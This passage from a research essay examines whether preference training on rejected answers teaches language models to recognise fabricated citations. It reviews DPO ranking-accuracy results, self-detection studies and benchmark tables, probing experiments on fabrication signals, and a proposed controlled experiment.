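
On its own, the copy trained on right answers would choose salt water. But the ratio is higher for table salt, because the copy trained on wrong answers gives salt water a much higher probability.

On test questions, the copy trained on wrong answers gave wrong options a higher probability than before and right options a lower one, although its fine-tuning had included no right answers. The judge did almost as well when the untrained base model replaced the copy trained on right answers. The jump of nearly 15 percentage points between 64 and 128 wrong answers took only eight extra training updates.

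Hamdan and Yuret argue that a few hundred wrong answers can't supply the facts needed for the test questions, so the knowledge must already have been in the model. On this account, negative examples teach a model to use what it has retained. The same could be true of references, but only those to works that left a trace in the weights.

Some of the gain evidently doesn't depend on learning what a plausible mistake looks like. Accuracy reached 81% when the wrong answers were near misses, but it still reached about 70% when they were unrelated text from a different test, compared with 66% after training only to imitate right answers. Subtracting a second model's likelihood may help simply by cancelling the advantage of common phrases.

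The model may instead be learning to recognise style. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation of a passage, the ratio raised accuracy from 84.7% to 96.3%. But a language model wrote the wrong continuations and people wrote the right ones, so the second copy could have learned to spot machine-written text. Fabricated references are likewise written by a model and real ones by people.

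The experiment also used imitation rather than a penalty. It shows that wrong answers contain information a judge can use on new questions, but not that a model penalised for those answers would use that information when it writes.

Earlier work on DPO gives some reason for doubt. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured ranking accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which a model gives the accepted answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Most of the preference-trained models they tested scored below 60% on common datasets. They also trained three models with DPO. In one of them, Pythia 2.8B, fewer than 10% of the training pairs that began in the wrong order had switched by the time the loss on held-out data was lowest. Training mostly widened the gap in pairs that were already in the right order.

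The DPO loss allows this because it measures change relative to the frozen copy. Let c be the log of how many times likelier the rejected answer is than the accepted one under that copy. Chen, Malladi and colleagues prove that the model gets the order right only when

L_DPO ≤ −log σ(β · c)

With β = 0.1, the loss for every pair starts at 0.69. If the rejected answer starts out 10 times as likely as the chosen one, the chosen answer becomes the more likely of the two once the loss falls below 0.58. If the rejected answer starts out a million times as likely, the loss has to fall below 0.22. A factor of a million is not unusual for text, because 20 extra tokens in the chosen answer, each with a probability of 0.5, are enough to produce it.

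Developers often report a more flattering figure called reward accuracy, which counts a pair as correct if training has made the good answer more likely relative to the bad one. Suppose an invented reference was 1,000 times as likely as a real one before training and is 100 times as likely afterwards. That pair counts as correct, but the model will still write the invented reference far more often.

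Ranking accuracy is an imperfect measure of recognition, though. A model can easily assign a higher probability to a one-line abstention than to a page of well-sourced prose, just because the abstention is shorter. Zephyr-7B-DPO ranked 42% of pairs correctly on one dataset, or 54% after a correction for length. Better ranking doesn't guarantee better writing either. Late in DPO training, Pythia's ranking accuracy kept rising while its answers fared worse with a GPT-4 judge.

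These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and all the training runs used one dataset of conversations. Later research has looked more at what models write and at which outputs gain the probability that others lose. The ranking study suggested that newly sampled answers might work better than a fixed set, and Chuang and colleagues later found this for citations.

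### Asking a model about references

Some models can detect many of the references they invent. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) had six models each list 1,000 titles on computer science topics. They counted a title as invented if a web search for its exact words found nothing. The results matched the judgments of four human experts on at least 99 of 100 titles. By this measure, GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles and the smallest Llama 2 model 68.3%.

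They then asked each model about its own titles in two ways. In the direct method, they asked ten times whether the paper existed and counted the yes answers. In the indirect method, they asked in three separate sessions who had written it and compared the lists of names. The indirect method borrows from detectives, who interview witnesses separately and ask open questions. For example, one model gave lists with no name in common for "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey".

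GPT-4's AUC was 0.887 with the simplest direct question and 0.878 with the indirect method. Combining direct and indirect questions did slightly better. GPT-3 and the two smaller Llama 2 models did poorly with both methods.

GPT-4 could therefore often identify citations that it had just invented. Agrawal and colleagues take this as a sign that the problem lies partly in how models generate text, not only in what they have retained. A developer could use this ability to filter answers without further training. But the study doesn't show where the ability came from, because it compared finished models and didn't vary their training.

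The failures are consistent with the models relying on familiarity. GPT-4 invented the title "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and, in all three sessions, named Hillier and Lieberman as its authors, because the title closely resembled their famous textbook, *Introduction to Operations Research*. Direct questions also tended to fail on plausible titles, such as those of surveys that nobody has written. The indirect method sometimes treated a real paper as invented because the model could produce its title but not recall its authors.

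Those models are several generations old. *HALLMARK* gave newer ones 1,119 references, one at a time, and asked for a verdict without search. This table shows some of the results:

| Model | Bad references flagged | Good references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 23% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16% |
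| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% |

The two Claude models separated good references from bad much better than DeepSeek-V3.2 did, although all three flagged about the same share of bad ones. The gap between the two columns is 43 points for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, but GPT-5.1 flagged a larger share of both good and bad references.

A model's verdicts can thus change without improving, just as its written citations can. If training on rejected references moved a model's figures from Gemini's to GPT-5.1's, the model would catch 36 percentage points more of the bad references, but its false alarm rate would rise by the same amount. It would not clearly be better at telling good references from bad ones.

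These figures don't measure how well models judge references they made up themselves. Researchers made most of the bad references by altering real ones or having language models write them, and some types, such as those with a future publication date, can be detected without knowing the literature. The real references were mostly to machine-learning papers from major conferences between 2021 and 2023, which a model is unusually likely to have seen. References to obscure works in other fields would probably be harder to judge.

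*GhostCite* (2026) reports much worse results than *HALLMARK*. It tested 13 models, with web search switched on, on 50 valid and 50 invalid references. Their average accuracy was 38%. Giving the same verdict every time would have scored 50%, so lack of knowledge alone doesn't explain the result. The only model above 50% was ERNIE, with 56%. It caught all 50 invalid references but also flagged 44 of the 50 valid ones. The two studies used different entries and instructions, so the gap between them can't be attributed to the models alone.

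### Signals inside the network

A probe can find information in a model that affects neither the model's verdicts nor its writing. Naboulsi looked for a fabrication signal in Tülu-3-8B, the final model in the smaller of his two Llama series. He used 4,587 references that the model had written, 2,363 fabricated and 2,224 real.

He first trained a probe on 4,026 true and false statements about general knowledge and science. It scored an AUC of 0.947 on other statements of that kind, but 0.434 on the references. Twenty probes trained on shuffled labels scored between 0.398 and 0.625, so 0.434 is no different from chance. A second probe, trained on about half of the references, scored 0.886 on references from other questions. Tülu-3-8B therefore carries a readable signal that correlates with fabrication, but this signal differs from the one that separates true statements from false ones in general.

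Naboulsi checked whether the second probe was merely detecting difficult questions. He measured difficulty by how rarely the base model gave any citation when answering a question. A probe trained to predict that measure scored only 0.522 at identifying fabricated references, so difficulty in this sense does not explain the second probe's performance.

The probe may be detecting the wording of the references. A classifier that Naser trained only on the text of references had an AUC of 0.876, and a network's activations reflect the text it is processing. The probe's high score therefore doesn't by itself show that the network holds more information than an outside program could get from the wording. To show that, a probe would have to beat a text-only classifier on the same references. These two scores come from different references and can't be compared closely.

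Naboulsi also averaged the activations over all the tokens of each reference, so the probe used the complete reference. A model writing a reference has to choose the first word of the title before the rest exists. If the signal becomes clear only halfway through an invented title, it could help a judge but would come too late for the model to abstain without leaving part of that title in its answer.

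The experiment also doesn't show where the signal comes from. Naboulsi probed only the finished model, compressed to fit his hardware. A researcher could pass the same references through the published copies from all four training stages and look for a change in the signal after DPO. Even a clear increase at that stage would reflect general preference training, not training on rejected citations in particular. Naboulsi rules out the claim that the model knows a citation is fake.

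Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, found that the signal of an error may differ between parts of a reference. They trained separate probes for wrong titles, authors, years, venues and DOIs in references by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Each probe worked on its own part, with AUCs from 0.81 to 0.92, but scored only 0.46 to 0.59 on the others. Learning to avoid wrong authors might therefore do little to prevent invented titles, at least in this model.

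They also tested whether the model uses these signals. For each part of a reference, they picked out between 30 and 224 neurons whose activity predicted errors, then changed that activity while the model wrote. The table shows the percentage of correct entries. Each row covers one part of the reference and the neurons picked out for it.

| Part | Unchanged | Neurons switched off | Random neurons switched off | Neurons amplified fourfold |
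|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3 | 82.8 | 59.9 | 4.7 |
| Authors | 17.5 | 23.7 | 15.3 | 8.5 |
| Year | 48.5 | 46.5 | 40.8 | 27.7 |
| Venue | 41.2 | 35.1 | 35.2 | 31.6 |
| DOI | 54.6 | 55.2 | 49.1 | 38.1 |

Switching off the chosen neurons made titles and authors about 6 percentage points more accurate, which suggests that those neurons contribute to the errors, but the evidence is weak. Each condition covered at most 100 references, so 6 points is about six references. Years and venues became less accurate, and the comparison with random neurons gives a p-value of 0.062, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

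Amplification had a larger effect, but the random neurons were only switched off, never amplified, so there is no matching control. Amplifying the title neurons also cut the share of correct authors to zero, which looks more like general damage to the network than a change in one kind of error. The experiment offers limited evidence that a network can use such a signal, but it didn't involve negative examples, so it offers no evidence that penalties create or strengthen one.

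### An experiment that would decide it

To find out what the negative examples contribute, a researcher could train several copies of one open model on the same rejected answers, using them in a different way for each copy:

- **Penalty.** DPO on pairs of accepted and rejected answers.
- **Label.** Imitation training on both kinds of answer, with "good" or "bad" in front.
- **Judge.** Training on the verdict alone, with no loss on the answer.
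- **Imitation only.** Training on the accepted answers, to show what happens without the rejected ones.
- **Shuffled penalty.** DPO with the accepted and rejected answers swapped in a random half of the pairs.

The shuffled copy matters most for testing the claim that penalties only shift outputs. Its training data contain the same text but no usable information about which references are bad. If its fabrication rate falls as much as the penalty copy's, the labels did not cause the improvement.

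The test references should come from subjects left out of training. The original model would write the fabricated ones, and the researcher would match each with a real reference that has the same subject, year, length and type of venue. A text-only classifier, trained on other pairs, should score close to 0.5 on these pairs. If it scores 0.8, the matching has failed, and any copy of the model could pass the test from style alone.

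The real works should fall into three groups: well known, rarely cited, and published after the model's training data ended. Without search, no copy of the model should do better than chance on the newest works. If one did, it would have to be using a difference in form between real and fabricated citations that the matching had missed, so this group also helps check the test itself. A copy that rejected all but the well-known works would be relying on familiarity.

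Tests should also cover faults other than fabrication. To test for citations that don't support their claims, each real paper should appear twice, once with a claim it supports and once with one it doesn't, and the prompt should include the relevant passage. Each weak source should also appear twice, once where it is reliable enough and once where it isn't. The right answer then depends on how the source is used, so a copy of the model that had only become less likely to cite Reddit would score 50%.

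The researcher would take the same measurements for every copy, and for the original model before training: the probability of each test reference, the verdict when asked about it, the score of a probe, and the selectivity of the citations that the copy writes in answer to new questions. Several outcomes would be informative:

| Result for the penalty copy on new references | Likely explanation |
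|---|---|
| Real and fabricated citations fall together, and verdicts stay the same | The outputs have shifted |
| Fabricated citations fall selectively, and verdicts stay the same | The model recognises bad references when writing but not when asked |
| Both improve, much more than in the shuffled copy | The negative examples have taught recognition |
| Neither improves, but the judge copy's verdicts do | The rejected answers held the information, and the penalty failed to convey it |

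If the penalty copy became selective, the researcher could switch off the activity that the probe reads and see whether the selectivity disappeared. As controls, the researcher could switch off and amplify random neurons. Every copy would need several training runs.

The same tests should then be repeated with search. The model then no longer needs to remember a work from training, but it has to look the work up and interpret the result. In *HALLMARK*, giving GPT-5.1 access to three databases raised the share of bad references it caught from 84% to 97%, but false alarms also rose, from 41% to 48%. The model tended to flag a reference as soon as one lookup found no match.

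*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) shows why the search results should include mistakes. It tested four LLM judges on whether cited documents were still in force, using a record of which documents had been replaced. With a correct record, the judges did almost as well as a simple lookup. When the researchers removed some entries, the judges missed many replaced documents that they had caught from the texts alone. Telling them the record was incomplete restored most of that ability in three of the four, but also brought back their false alarms.

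If the search index were perfect, a copy of the model that just repeated the search result would get every reference right. A citation test with search therefore needs some real works that the index lacks and some invented ones that it lists, like the phantom paper that Sakai and colleagues found in Google Scholar.
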